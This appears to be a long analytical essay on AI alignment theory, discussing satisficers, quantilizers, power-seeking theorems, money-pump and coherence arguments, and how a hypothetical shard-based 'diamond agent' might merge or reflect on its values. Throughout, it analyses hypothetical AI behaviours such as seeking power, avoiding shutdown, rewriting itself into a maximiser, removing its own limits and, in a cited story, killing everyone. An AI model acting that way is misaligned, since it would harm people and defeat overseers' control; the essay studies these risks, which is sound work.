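A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected *U*, but a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If a satisficer's own strategy is complicated and rewriting itself as a maximiser is simple, the rewrite may be the quickest way to reach its target.

Several readers objected that a satisficer which already expects to reach its target has no reason to become a maximiser. That is right, but a satisficer may not expect to reach its target. One reader, BruceyB, gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, who tosses a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows she will accept the nine because nine is enough, so before the toss she expects ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5.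 A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9. Sally can therefore expect to reach her target only by becoming a maximiser.

If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she could plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong thought this helped his case, because a satisficer that plans this way already acts like a maximiser. But it does so only when maximising is the only way to reach the target. If several strategies are good enough, it may pick one that a maximiser would reject.

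The argument fails if the limit applies to the number of paperclips itself. For an agent that values no paperclips beyond nine, both strategies in the game show are worth 8.5, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. The limit also protects it from absurd gambles. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it, while the agent with the limit would much rather have nine for certain. Armstrong answered that such an agent is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the rest of the dispute was about words.

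The kind of ceiling affects what the diamond agent would do. With a ceiling on the number of diamonds, the agent wouldn't want extra ones, but it would keep building vaults to protect those it had. It wouldn't need the vaults if the ceiling were on the expected number, but it might then gamble wildly or transform itself. Turner's training doesn't aim at either kind of ceiling, so we can't tell which the agent would acquire, if any.

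Attempts to repair Armstrong's satisficer have their own problems. Armstrong pointed out that if its designers also require the expected amount never to fall below the target, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, to avoid any evidence that would lower its estimate. The project *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* starts from agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. Overshooting then counts as a failure, which removes the reason to become a maximiser. But a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰³ diamonds also exactly meets a target of 1,000 expected diamonds, so such an agent needs another rule for choosing among the plans that hit the target.

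Armstrong's satisficer also needs one, because its definition doesn't specify which acceptable plan it will carry out. One acceptable plan is to build a helper that gathers resources without limit. One of his readers noted that the helper may keep gathering them after its maker is satisfied.

The diamond agent has some protection here, because its other shards would lose if it handed everything to a diamond maximiser. Another reader made this point about agents that want enough of several things. Armstrong replied that the targets reduce to one. Suppose the agent wants 1,000 diamonds and 50 games of chess, and *U* is the smaller of its surpluses over those two targets. The agent is satisfied when *U* is above zero, and it could build a maximiser of *U*. That maximiser would at least have to look after the chess as well as the diamonds, and the reader thought that the more things such an agent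 had to look after, the harder it would be for it to ruin things that weren't on its list.

### Satisficing and power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) contains a mathematical result that bears on satisficers. The paper defines a satisficer as an agent that picks at random, with equal chances, from all the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

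Their small example has three outcomes, worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent in some order, and a threshold of 3, so the agent chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. Two of the outcomes require staying switched on, and the third is being switched off. In two of the six ways to assign the values, being switched off is worth 0 and the agent certainly stays on. In the other four, it stays on half the time. Averaged over all six, it stays on two times in three, and it doesn't prefer being switched off under any assignment.

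This argument doesn't depend on the agent trying hard. The agent favours the larger group of outcomes because more of the ways to assign its values put acceptable outcomes there. Turner and Tadepalli prove versions of this for many kinds of agent, including those that maximise expected utility and those that minimise it. If power opens up many more outcomes than it closes off, most ways of shuffling the agent's values among outcomes will lead it to seek power. Turner concluded that asking an AI for a plan that makes "at least 100 paperclips" doesn't help much, since most qualifying plans may begin with gaining power.

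The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind don't establish what the argument for an AI catastrophe needs. One gap in the diamond case is that counting all six assignments shows how an agent would behave if its values were picked blindly, but training doesn't pick blindly. Someone who knows that the agent wants 1,000 diamonds and a few games of chess can work out what it would do. The theorem is more useful as a warning for people who don't know what the agent values, which may well include the trainers after Turner's training.

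### Putting a limit on effort

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a formal model of an agent that limits how hard it optimises. The designers start with a base distribution over plans that they mostly trust, such as the range of plans a person might come up with. The agent ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, say the top 1%.

This limits the danger, because no plan can become more than a hundred times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one plan in a million from the base distribution is disastrous. In the worst case, every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%, and the agent picks one with probability 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares choosing a plan this way to taking an apple at random from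 a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

How well the limit works depends on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers quantilizers whose base distribution gives every plan the same chance, so choosing less carefully doesn't make an agent safe if most of the plans it chooses from involve gaining power. A base distribution that imitates people is much safer, because people seldom try to take over the world. Somebody must also choose the fraction. A smaller one improves performance but raises the risk, and the agent may fail without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a study of agents whose reward signal contains errors, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust a similar threshold by itself. Risk also builds up with use. If each choice carries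 a one in 10,000 risk of disaster in the worst case, an agent that makes 10,000 choices could be expected to cause one disaster in that case.

A quantilizer also has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. If it wants endless diamonds and only its method of choosing restrains it, then removing that restraint is one of the plans it could choose, and quite possibly a highly ranked one.

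### Plans that fool the diamond shard

How hard Turner's agent searches matters for a similar reason, even though it isn't a quantilizer. The diamond shard's ratings of plans contain errors, and an agent that takes the top-rated plan tends to pick one it has overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose all plans would yield the same number of diamonds, and the rating errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten diamonds. On average, the agent would overrate its chosen plan by about 8 diamonds if it considered three plans, and by about 49 if it considered a million.

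Some errors could be much larger than that. Wentworth argued that if all the agent's shards are imperfect, there is probably some plan that exploits all their flaws at once. In reply, Turner imagined an agent whose diamond concept responds very strongly to plans that produce certain diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year, and asked whether it would fill the world with bacteria.

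Turner thinks the agent wouldn't look for plans that overexcite its diamond concept, because values steer the search for plans and are not its target. Pope said much the same of people and their inner ratings. Turner compares two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, so he gains by finding ways to fool her. The other wants to work hard, so fooling her does nothing for him. An agent that cares about diamonds is like the second child. If it understands its own thinking well enough, it can predict that looking for plans that overexcite its diamond concept will lead to bacteria, or to a false belief that it has succeeded, and not to diamonds, so its diamond shard bids against looking for them. Similarly, a person who values time with friends doesn't look for the thought that would best convince him he was having it, since he can see that he would end up daydreaming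 alone.

Kokotajlo rewrote this last example to be about a person who wants to help others and is considering whether to think much longer and harder, weighing many more possibilities, before deciding how to give. She might predict that she would waste her life on philosophy, or fall for a "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweighs everything else. Her wish to help people would then weigh against thinking harder, just as the wish for company weighs against daydreaming. Kokotajlo suspected that the two cases lie on a spectrum, and wondered whether he and other effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, had already talked themselves out of things that really helped. What makes an appeal to someone's values spurious? And if an agent considers every possible plan, isn't thinking hard the same as searching for the plan that fools it best?

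Turner called this a good question and said he was confident that the answer was no. He acknowledged that he did not yet have a rule for which highly rated plans an agent should decline to examine, but he thought the problem was tractable. His practical answer was that real agents never come close to considering every plan. He estimated that he usually considers three at most, and that most of the planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them.

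But an agent that considers only a few options at a time may still search hard, because many small searches can add up to a big one. Turner sketched a planner that generates five changes to its current plan, adopts the first that the diamond shard rates as an improvement, and repeats until it finds no more. By the reasoning used for quantilizers, each round can make a particular change at most five times as likely as it would be by chance. After 20 rounds, a particular series of changes could be up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, times as likely. This is an upper limit, and the actual effect may be far smaller.

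Human behaviour gives some evidence for both sides. As Turner says, people seldom set out to deceive themselves, yet they join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies. Turner replied that other people usually design those ideas to win converts. A participant in a related discussion answered that many of them come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas, and came to think that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had supposed.

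Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, suggested that a plan's appeal is spurious when the plan scores well on the agent's evaluations but badly on the ideal standard they approximate. The agent is loyal to that ideal and can predict that a very wide search will turn up such plans. Turner rejected the ideal standard because he thinks people have shards "all the way down". He may not need it for diamonds, since the agent can make a small batch by the new method and check what comes out. Kokotajlo's donor can't run such a test, and neither can an agent deciding whether to convert a distant galaxy, which it can do only once.

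Turner has given a good reason to think that an agent which values diamonds, unlike one built to get high ratings, won't try to fool itself. But Kokotajlo's question shows that lacking this motive doesn't limit the size of the agent's mistakes, because an honest search also favours plans the agent overrates, and the agent can't always tell beforehand which lines of thought will mislead it. How serious this is depends on how many badly overrated plans there are and how often the agent's habits of thought lead to them, and nobody in the exchange had figures for either.

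The answer also depends on how the diamond value's bid grows with the number of diamonds. If the bid has no ceiling, a plan that the agent mistakenly expects to produce 10²⁰ diamonds beats every sound plan, and so does a one in a million chance of that many. If the bid levels off at 1,000 diamonds, the mistaken plan can at best tie with a sound plan that is certain to produce 1,000. The agent can still be wrong about how safe its vaults are, but that error can add at most 1 to the score.

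## Does the threat of exploitation force the shards into one utility function?

Near the end of Turner's story, the agent stops to look at some nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. The nearby diamonds would still have been there afterwards, so the agent could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the others later. Turner calls this better order a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one subshard gets more of what it favours and none gets less. He expects the agent to notice losses like this and rewrite itself to avoid them, until it has a single utility function that is active in every situation.

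The agent could fix this mistake without a utility function. The acquiring subshard scores "take the offer, then look" above "look now", and the seeing subshard scores them equally if its score depends on total time spent looking rather than on looking this minute. An agent that considered both plans would therefore choose the better one with the shards it already has. It wouldn't have to decide how many diamonds a minute of looking is worth, which a utility function would fix for every possible choice. Turner's conclusion needs a further argument, usually that an agent without a utility function can always be exploited.

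### The mine and the display

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the agent has a purse of loose diamonds and a mine with ten diamonds left. A dealer has a display case with two diamonds in it. The acquiring subshard is always active and bids one point per diamond. The seeing subshard adds 20 points for owning the display, but only while the display is in view.

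In the showroom, the display is worth 22 points to the agent and the mine 10, so it trades the mine and one loose diamond for the display. Outside, the display is worth only 2 points, so the agent trades it and another diamond to get the mine back. The agent loses two diamonds each round, so after 50 rounds it has the same mine and 100 fewer diamonds.

If the agent had spent an hour admiring the display between swaps, it would have got something in return. So suppose the dealer hurries it out after each swap. The acquiring subshard has then clearly lost, because it cares about diamonds both inside and outside the showroom. Once outside, an agent that cared only about diamonds in view wouldn't mind how many it had left. The pump works on Turner's agent because one of its subshards is active almost everywhere, and repairs will tend to serve that subshard.

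The exploitation also works only if the agent is short-sighted. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson holds that a money pump reveals a fault in someone's preferences only if they know in advance every trade they will face. An agent that knew the dealer's routine could reason backwards and predict that it would buy back the mine as soon as it was outside, so taking the display would leave it with the mine and two fewer diamonds. Neither subshard favours that outcome. Turner expects his agent to learn to make such predictions, much as a person learns that walking past a bag of pretzels will make him want some.

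But foresight creates another opening for exploitation. Suppose the agent has to pass through the showroom, and the dealer will offer the first swap and then leave town. Before going in, the agent foresees that it will end up with the display and one diamond fewer. It now values that outcome at 1 point and the mine at 10, so it would pay any price below nine diamonds for a lock that stopped it from trading away the mine it already owns.

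Gustafsson uses a similar trick against preferences that run in a circle even when the situation stays the same. A job candidate in 1955 prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers that to the full professorship. A dean can charge her $20 for each change of contract and lead her around the circle repeatedly. If she has foresight, he can instead start by asking for $20 to confirm the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post and then the assistant post. She keeps the full professorship for free only if she turns down both. She knows that she would take the assistant post at the last step, so she would take the associate post at the step before. She pays the $20 at the start because she prefers the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post.

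### Who would make the agent stop?

To keep profiting from the agent, a dealer has to know which sights activate which subshards, control the order of the offers and keep the agent from noticing. In Turner's story, nobody is left to do this by the time of the values handshake, because the AI has already killed everyone and removed its rivals. The agent could still lose diamonds through bad luck, for example if its route to the mine passed a showroom every day. But it can stop these losses with one new habit, refusing to trade the mine at all.

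Training can remove waste that the agent never notices. A participant in the debate over these arguments pointed out that an agent which considers one trade at a time may not object to trading in circles, since each trade gives it what it prefers at that moment. Something else has to add up the losses, such as a training process that gives less reward to an agent with fewer diamonds left. Turner's curriculum would weaken a habit that delayed the agent on its way to a diamond, but it might not weaken a habit that used up the agent's resources.

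The agent's own repairs can go further than either of these, because the agent can imagine losses it has never suffered. To make such a repair, it has to understand itself well enough to predict what it will want in other situations, and the shards active when it thinks of the repair have to favour making it.

All three would push the agent to waste fewer diamonds, but towards a single utility function only if an agent without one always wastes something.

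### Is there a theorem?

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that there are "coherence theorems" to this effect. An agent is coherent in this sense if one utility function can describe its choices. These writers say that any agent we can't describe as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none, as when Turner's agent loses the 100 diamonds. They argue that capable agents won't choose dominated strategies, and so will behave like expected-utility maximisers.

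The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that people cite and concluded that none of them shows this. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries and has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
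- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. The theorem isn't about exploitation, and it doesn't rule out an agent that breaks an axiom and never loses by it. "Dutch book" arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that an agent avoids dominated strategies only if it maximises expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

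Someone can still use money pumps to argue for the axioms one by one, as Gustafsson does. He finds the arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, and nearly so for continuity. But they rest on assumptions about how the agent makes decisions. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so those three arguments fail if completeness does.

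### Gaps in the agent's preferences

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone choosing between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, is indifferent, and adding a bill to either pot will make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't create one. That person has a gap in their preferences, which completeness forbids. Completeness therefore needs defending, even though an agent faced with two options has to do something.

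An agent that follows the score for plans has no gaps in its preferences within any one situation, because every plan gets a number. It does have gaps if we count only preferences that hold in all situations. In every situation, the agent prefers the mine to the same mine with one diamond missing. But it has no preference between the mine and the display that holds in every situation, and removing one diamond from the mine doesn't create one. In Thornley's notation, the mine is A, the mine with one diamond missing is A-minus and the display is B.

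The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents like this. The agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-minus. It has no preference against either swap, so it may make both and end up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

The agent may merge its shards into one utility function, but nothing forces it to. Under a policy Thornley proposes, the agent avoids exploitation by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has given up A for B, it refuses to trade B for A-minus. It loses nothing by its own standards, since it didn't prefer A-minus to B.

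Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that these are transitive and that the agent knows what trades are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and some further option C. The policy forbids B. This would make the agent act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both remaining options would be worse than A, and an agent that reasoned backwards would have kept A.

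Thornley's policy conflicts with what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what lies ahead. Under the policy, an agent must refuse the poorer mine if it gave up the mine to get the display, but may accept it if the display was a gift. Gustafsson argues that escaping money pumps by sticking resolutely to a plan creates other problems. Even if he is right about rationality, what matters for AI is what the machine will do, and a machine with a memory could presumably follow the policy.

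An agent made of shards would find the policy harder to follow. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, but our agent's preferences change. Outside the showroom, it values the poorer mine at 9 points and the display at 2, so following the policy would mean giving up 7 points because of a choice it made when another subshard was active. Some other shard, perhaps a learned dislike of being cheated, would have to outweigh that difference. An agent with real gaps in its preferences gives up nothing by following the policy, but one whose preferences shift between situations needs something like willpower.

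### A rock, a wolf and a slow conversion

Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing axioms himself. For transitivity, he would charge a penny a trade to anyone whose preferences were circular. For completeness, he would take any two goods an agent couldn't compare and swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. The complete class theorem would supply the rest of the argument.

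Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would object to the swaps that completed a pump. The penny trades also rule out only circular preferences, and an agent can violate transitivity without having any. It might prefer A to B and B to C, yet have a gap between A and C. Another participant tried to pump this agent by letting it choose C over A, then charging it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would take A at the start, because it would see that choosing C led to A minus two pennies.

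Yudkowsky objected that anyone could "refute" such theorems by pointing to a rock, which has no preferences and so never loses by them. He asked for an example of a powerful agent whose behaviour was incoherent but not dominated. Thornley thought the rock was a poor comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He offered an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with a preferential gap between A and B, but gave little detail about what it would do.

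Thornley's kind of agent might take either option when choosing between the mine and the display, or between the display and the poorer mine. But it always takes the full mine over the poorer one. If taking either option meant valuing them equally, all three would have the same utility, which contradicts the last choice. Yet the agent never ends up with the poorer mine after giving up the full one. Thornley therefore has a good answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, at least when the agent knows what offers are coming.

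A reader thought that an agent with one gap was only slightly different from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but said that an agent could have any number of gaps, which could make it behave quite differently. He also conceded that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it much, may well get something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He objected to the claim that the threat of exploitation will turn an agent into an expected-utility maximiser if it didn't start as one.

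Others suspected that the policy indirectly gives the agent complete preferences. Once the agent has given up the mine for the display, it refuses the poorer mine every time, just as it would if it preferred the display. Each such choice settles how the agent treats another pair of options, so an agent with a long history might look as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepted that this could happen, but only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

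He also suggested that preferring an option might involve more than reliably choosing it, such as taking every opportunity to make it more likely. The reader who had raised the point replied that an agent that passed up such opportunities could be exploited with lotteries over the same options.

If an agent does become coherent in this way, the result depends on the order of its experiences. Suppose two copies of our agent have the same shards, but one first meets the dealer in the showroom and the other first meets him outside. If each sticks to its first choice, the first copy will behave as if it ranked the display above the mine, and the second as if it ranked the mine above the display.

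The policy also has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, and one reader asked whether it could put that memory to better use. The same reader doubted that the policy would help when a hostile party controls the options, since a sheep can't stop a clever wolf from eating it just by refusing.

### Two people and a pizza

Wentworth once argued that a market of traders can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function. Soares persuaded him that he was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, explains why, using the example of a pizza the two have to share. They score three of the toppings as follows.

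| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Someone occasionally offers to exchange John and David's pizza for another, and either can veto the exchange. John vetoes exchanging mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni and those two exchanges would have got them there.

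They could agree to drop these vetoes, but that might be unfair. Suppose they receive one offer an evening. On 20 evenings they can swap mushroom for anchovy, and on 50 they can swap anchovy for pepperoni. If neither uses his veto, David gains 2 points on each of the 20 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 50, so he ends up 10 points worse off.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John always gives way, and David gives way with a probability of 40%. Then 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and, on average, 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. On average, that leaves 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni and the same number of anchovy, so John and David each gain 20 points.

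Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The mine, the poorer mine and the display are such a case. An agent that can make these contracts with itself will keep making them until a utility function describes its preferences. They offer this argument as a sketch and list some weaknesses. The parties may disagree about which offers are likely, or fail to agree on terms. John and David also, oddly, think ahead when they sign the contract but judge each pizza on its own afterwards.

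Thornley built his answer on that last point. He proposed a broader policy, the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series would be at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses freely among the rest. An agent that foresees both exchanges will accept anchovy in order to get pepperoni, so the contract wouldn't improve its outcome. An agent that can't foresee them doesn't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A designer who noticed the loss, or a training process that penalised it, might change the agent, but that is a different argument from the one about agents repairing themselves.

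Wentworth replied that an agent can think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answered that the agent can treat anchovy as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that it will later be offered pepperoni, it can work out how likely it is to end up with each topping and compare that lottery with keeping mushroom. He argued that whichever option it then chooses won't be dominated.

That is true of each choice separately, but David and John can still pass up a gain over a series of choices. On any one of the 70 evenings, refusing the offer is better for one of them, so the rule allows it. But if they refuse every evening, they both miss the 20 points. The rule forbids this only if they apply it to the whole series.

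An agent that plans on that scale begins to look like an expected-utility maximiser. If we count David's points double and add John's, mushroom scores 4, while anchovy and pepperoni both score 7. Someone maximising this total would always trade mushroom for anchovy and be content to let chance decide between anchovy and pepperoni, as the contract does. More generally, if the parties care about their average scores and can randomise, any plan that can't be improved for one without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

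Thornley is right that the agent doesn't need a fixed ranking in advance, because his rule doesn't determine the weights. But Wentworth and Lorell are probably right that an agent that plans its whole future and wastes nothing will act as if it had a fixed ranking.

Unlike John and David, shards don't have vetoes, because a strong bid outweighs a weak one when the agent scores plans. A shard that pushes only in ways that have worked before also can't propose a contract, so the agent's planner would have to think of one and the shards' bids would have to favour it. The terms would depend on bargaining between the shards.

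Wentworth also argued that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent would lose nothing by filling the gaps in its preferences, which seems hard to answer. Thornley agreed. An agent that has no preference between two options and later acquires one won't do anything that it objects to now, so it has no obvious reason to protect the gap. Thornley called this a serious limitation, because in *The Shutdown Problem* he proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful without resisting shutdown.

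### What a utility function leaves open

If the shards do end up with one utility function, it could be any of the following, and the agent would treat a distant asteroid full of diamonds very differently in each case.

| What the agent's utility measures | What it does about the asteroid |
|---|---|
| The number of diamonds it owns | Mines it |
| The number it owns, up to 1,000 | Mines it only if its 1,000 are at risk |
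| Time spent looking at diamonds | Keeps one diamond in view, and mines only if that helps it to last longer |
| Times it has left a room without looking at the diamond there (fewer is better) | Leaves it alone |

All four satisfy the axioms. The last is a coherent version of a context-bound value, much like valuing promise-keeping. Someone can care a great deal about keeping her promises without wanting to make more promises just to keep them. An agent with this value might avoid a room that it would have to hurry through, but it has no reason to fill the universe with diamonds. The dealer can't exploit it either, because it can look at the display without buying it.

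Merging the shards into one utility function doesn't remove a limit on how many diamonds the agent wants. If the diamond shard's utility levels off at 1,000 diamonds and the chess shard's at 50 games, any weighted sum of the two also levels off, and no choice of weights will make the agent want a 1,001st diamond for its own sake. The combined utility can grow without limit as diamonds increase only if at least one shard's utility already did.

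In one extreme case, the threat of exploitation falls on the agent that wants endless diamonds. Imagine a ticket that pays two diamonds with probability ½, four with probability ¼, eight with probability ⅛ and so on for ever. Each possible prize adds one diamond to the expected value, so the total is infinite. An agent that values every diamond equally would rather have this ticket than any fixed number of diamonds. Whatever its first ticket pays, it will trade the winnings plus one more diamond for a new ticket, and it can foresee this before seeing the result. An agent whose value levels off doesn't have this problem. Nobody can issue such tickets, and *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the problem by considering only lotteries with a finite number of possible outcomes. Still, the example makes it hard to argue that fear of exploitation would lead an agent to want diamonds without limit.

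An agent with one utility function is a diamond maximiser only if the function assigns every diamond the same value, wherever it is and however many the agent already has, and diamonds outweigh everything else. We can expect such an agent to consume the universe only if we also assume that it can keep turning resources into diamonds.

Turner's acquiring subshard nearly meets these conditions, unless it has a high ceiling, and his seeing subshard meets hardly any of them. Both could survive in a coherent agent, so whether the agent becomes a maximiser depends partly on which subshard has more influence when the agent reflects on its values.

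## What does reflection do to values tied to particular situations?

Turner's agent begins to reason about itself because it keeps learning to predict what it will see next, which depends partly on what it does. An agent about to open a door has to take that decision into account to predict what it will see. So it learns roughly which subshards will influence its choices in which situations. Turner expects its shards to favour gaining more of this self-knowledge, since it helps with nearly any plan. The agent logs its own activity, tracks how its values shift from place to place and reads about how systems like it work.

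Such an agent will discover that a diamond on the table affects it much more than one across town. It then has to decide whether this is a fault and, if so, which way to correct it.

### The loudest value need not win

Soares argued that the result depends heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts among its values. He noted that people probably couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand others one by one, yet they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this about himself could conclude that he ought to care about people he can't see, or that he ought to care no more about the people in front of him than about the ones under the bomb. Either conclusion would make him consistent, and we can't predict from his earlier feelings which one he will reach.

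The agent could decide that diamonds matter wherever they are, which might turn it into something like a maximiser. Or it could decide that the diamond on the table matters as little as all the others, and lose interest in diamonds altogether.

Soares's other example is a person who really enjoys attacking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. We can't infer from the enjoyment's greater strength that it will survive once the person thinks it over. In the same way, a diamond shard that dominates the agent's behaviour during training might not dominate when the agent reflects.

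Philosophers have studied a similar process in people, the method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) formalises the method so that it can run as a computer simulation, and argues that two people can start from the same place and each have a unique equilibrium that differs from the other's, because of details in how they bring principles and cases into line. That supports Soares's claim about sensitivity. It doesn't show how far apart two copies of Turner's agent would end up, and perhaps every outcome they could reach contains plenty of diamonds.

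One reader found Soares's examples unconvincing. The reader argued that human morality is full of contradictions because evolution never trained people to care about others as such. At most, it trained them to look trustworthy to likely partners. Turner's trainers, in contrast, reward the agent every time it reaches a diamond. This is a fair point about the subshard for acquiring diamonds. The argument is weaker for the subshard for seeing them, which is a by-product of training, much as concern for strangers may be a by-product of evolution.

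### Would the diamond shard allow it?

Soares complained that Turner's passage on reflection showed only that the agent would learn it had shards. Turner answered that his argument came in the passages after that one. Suppose the agent mostly chooses whatever leads to more diamonds, and it considers adopting a utility function that wouldn't produce any. It predicts that the change would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects it. Soares expected the agent to end up filling the universe with something that wasn't really diamond. Turner asked why the diamond shard wouldn't bid that plan down for that reason.

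A defender of shard theory made the same argument about an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Such an agent might well settle on a utility function to keep daydreams about dogs from interfering with its work. But it wouldn't pick one that led it to fill half the universe with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones, because its present shards would weigh against that result. Any utility function it chose would have to lead to roughly normal outcomes, as far as the agent could foresee.

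That last condition is important. The other person in the exchange replied that individual shards may not be very smart or rational, and might pick a bad utility function. The agent also judges each proposal with its own concept of a diamond. If that concept includes convincing fakes, its diamond shard won't steer it away from a future full of them. Turner's claim applied only if the agent had a strong diamond shard when its values settled. He thought the basic case was pretty strong but wanted much more serious work on it, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

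Turner thought a shard's strong influence in its own situations is some evidence that it will last, because people are more likely to endorse things they often do and greatly enjoy, although counterexamples come easily to mind. To last, a shard must also be active when the agent reflects, and across a broad range of situations. The pleasure of attacking a rival group is vulnerable because it directly opposes other powerful shards, such as kindness and empathy, which are active during reflection. Turner concluded that shards don't vanish for mysterious reasons, and that direct conflict with powerful shards is one particular way to lose them.

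Diamond-making and power-seeking conflict less, since they only compete for energy and materials. Looking at diamonds causes even less conflict, because it takes only time and no shard on Turner's list works against it.

### What is on the desk when the agent decides

An agent can have enough reason to remove a shard even when the gain is small, if that shard is hardly active when the agent makes the decision. Suppose the agent uses the score for plans to decide whether to delete its seeing subshard. The acquiring subshard bids +2, because the agent would gain some time for finding diamonds, and the seeing subshard bids −10. The acquiring subshard is fully active everywhere. The seeing subshard's activation is 1 when a diamond is in view and 0.05 when none is. Keeping the seeing subshard scores 0.

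In a bare office, deletion scores 2 − 0.05 · 10 = 1.5, so the agent deletes the subshard. With a diamond on the desk, deletion scores 2 − 10 = −8, so the agent keeps it. The agent's values are the same in both cases, and only the presence of the diamond changes the decision. The agent can reconsider a decision to keep the subshard but can't easily undo a deletion. A single decision in the bare office is therefore enough to lose the subshard, unless the agent has already protected it while in front of a diamond.

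The agent might save the subshard by first making a smaller repair. As we saw, it can learn to take time-limited offers before it stops to look. If that habit removes most of the waste, deleting the subshard might gain only 0.2. The score for deleting it in the bare office is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the agent keeps the subshard even there.

A reader of the exchange between Soares and Turner put much more weight on which shards are active during reflection. On this view, the agent's final values will mostly extend the one or few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, rather than average all the shards by strength. The most likely candidates are drives to do science or to gain power, since these connect to the planning machinery that does the reflecting. The agent would treat its other shards as the reader treats his urge to eat ice cream when he sees it. He doesn't believe that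 eating ice cream is a basic moral good, and when he acts on his reflective values he has to plan around the urge.

If that is right, the seeing subshard is unlikely to survive and the acquiring subshard faces serious competition. But the reader offered no mechanism that would confine reflection to so few shards, and wanted a theory of which ones survive. Pope's example of people who keep Oreos out of reach is consistent with this view, since they act on reflective values to manage an urge, but they still have the urge.

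As a remedy, another reader suggested treating reflection as one more situation in which shards can be active. The trainers could get the agent to think about its values and reward it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. It is unclear how much the diamond shard that grew in the mazes would carry over to reflection. Some of it may carry over without this extra training, since the agent will reflect on itself a little in ordinary training anyway.

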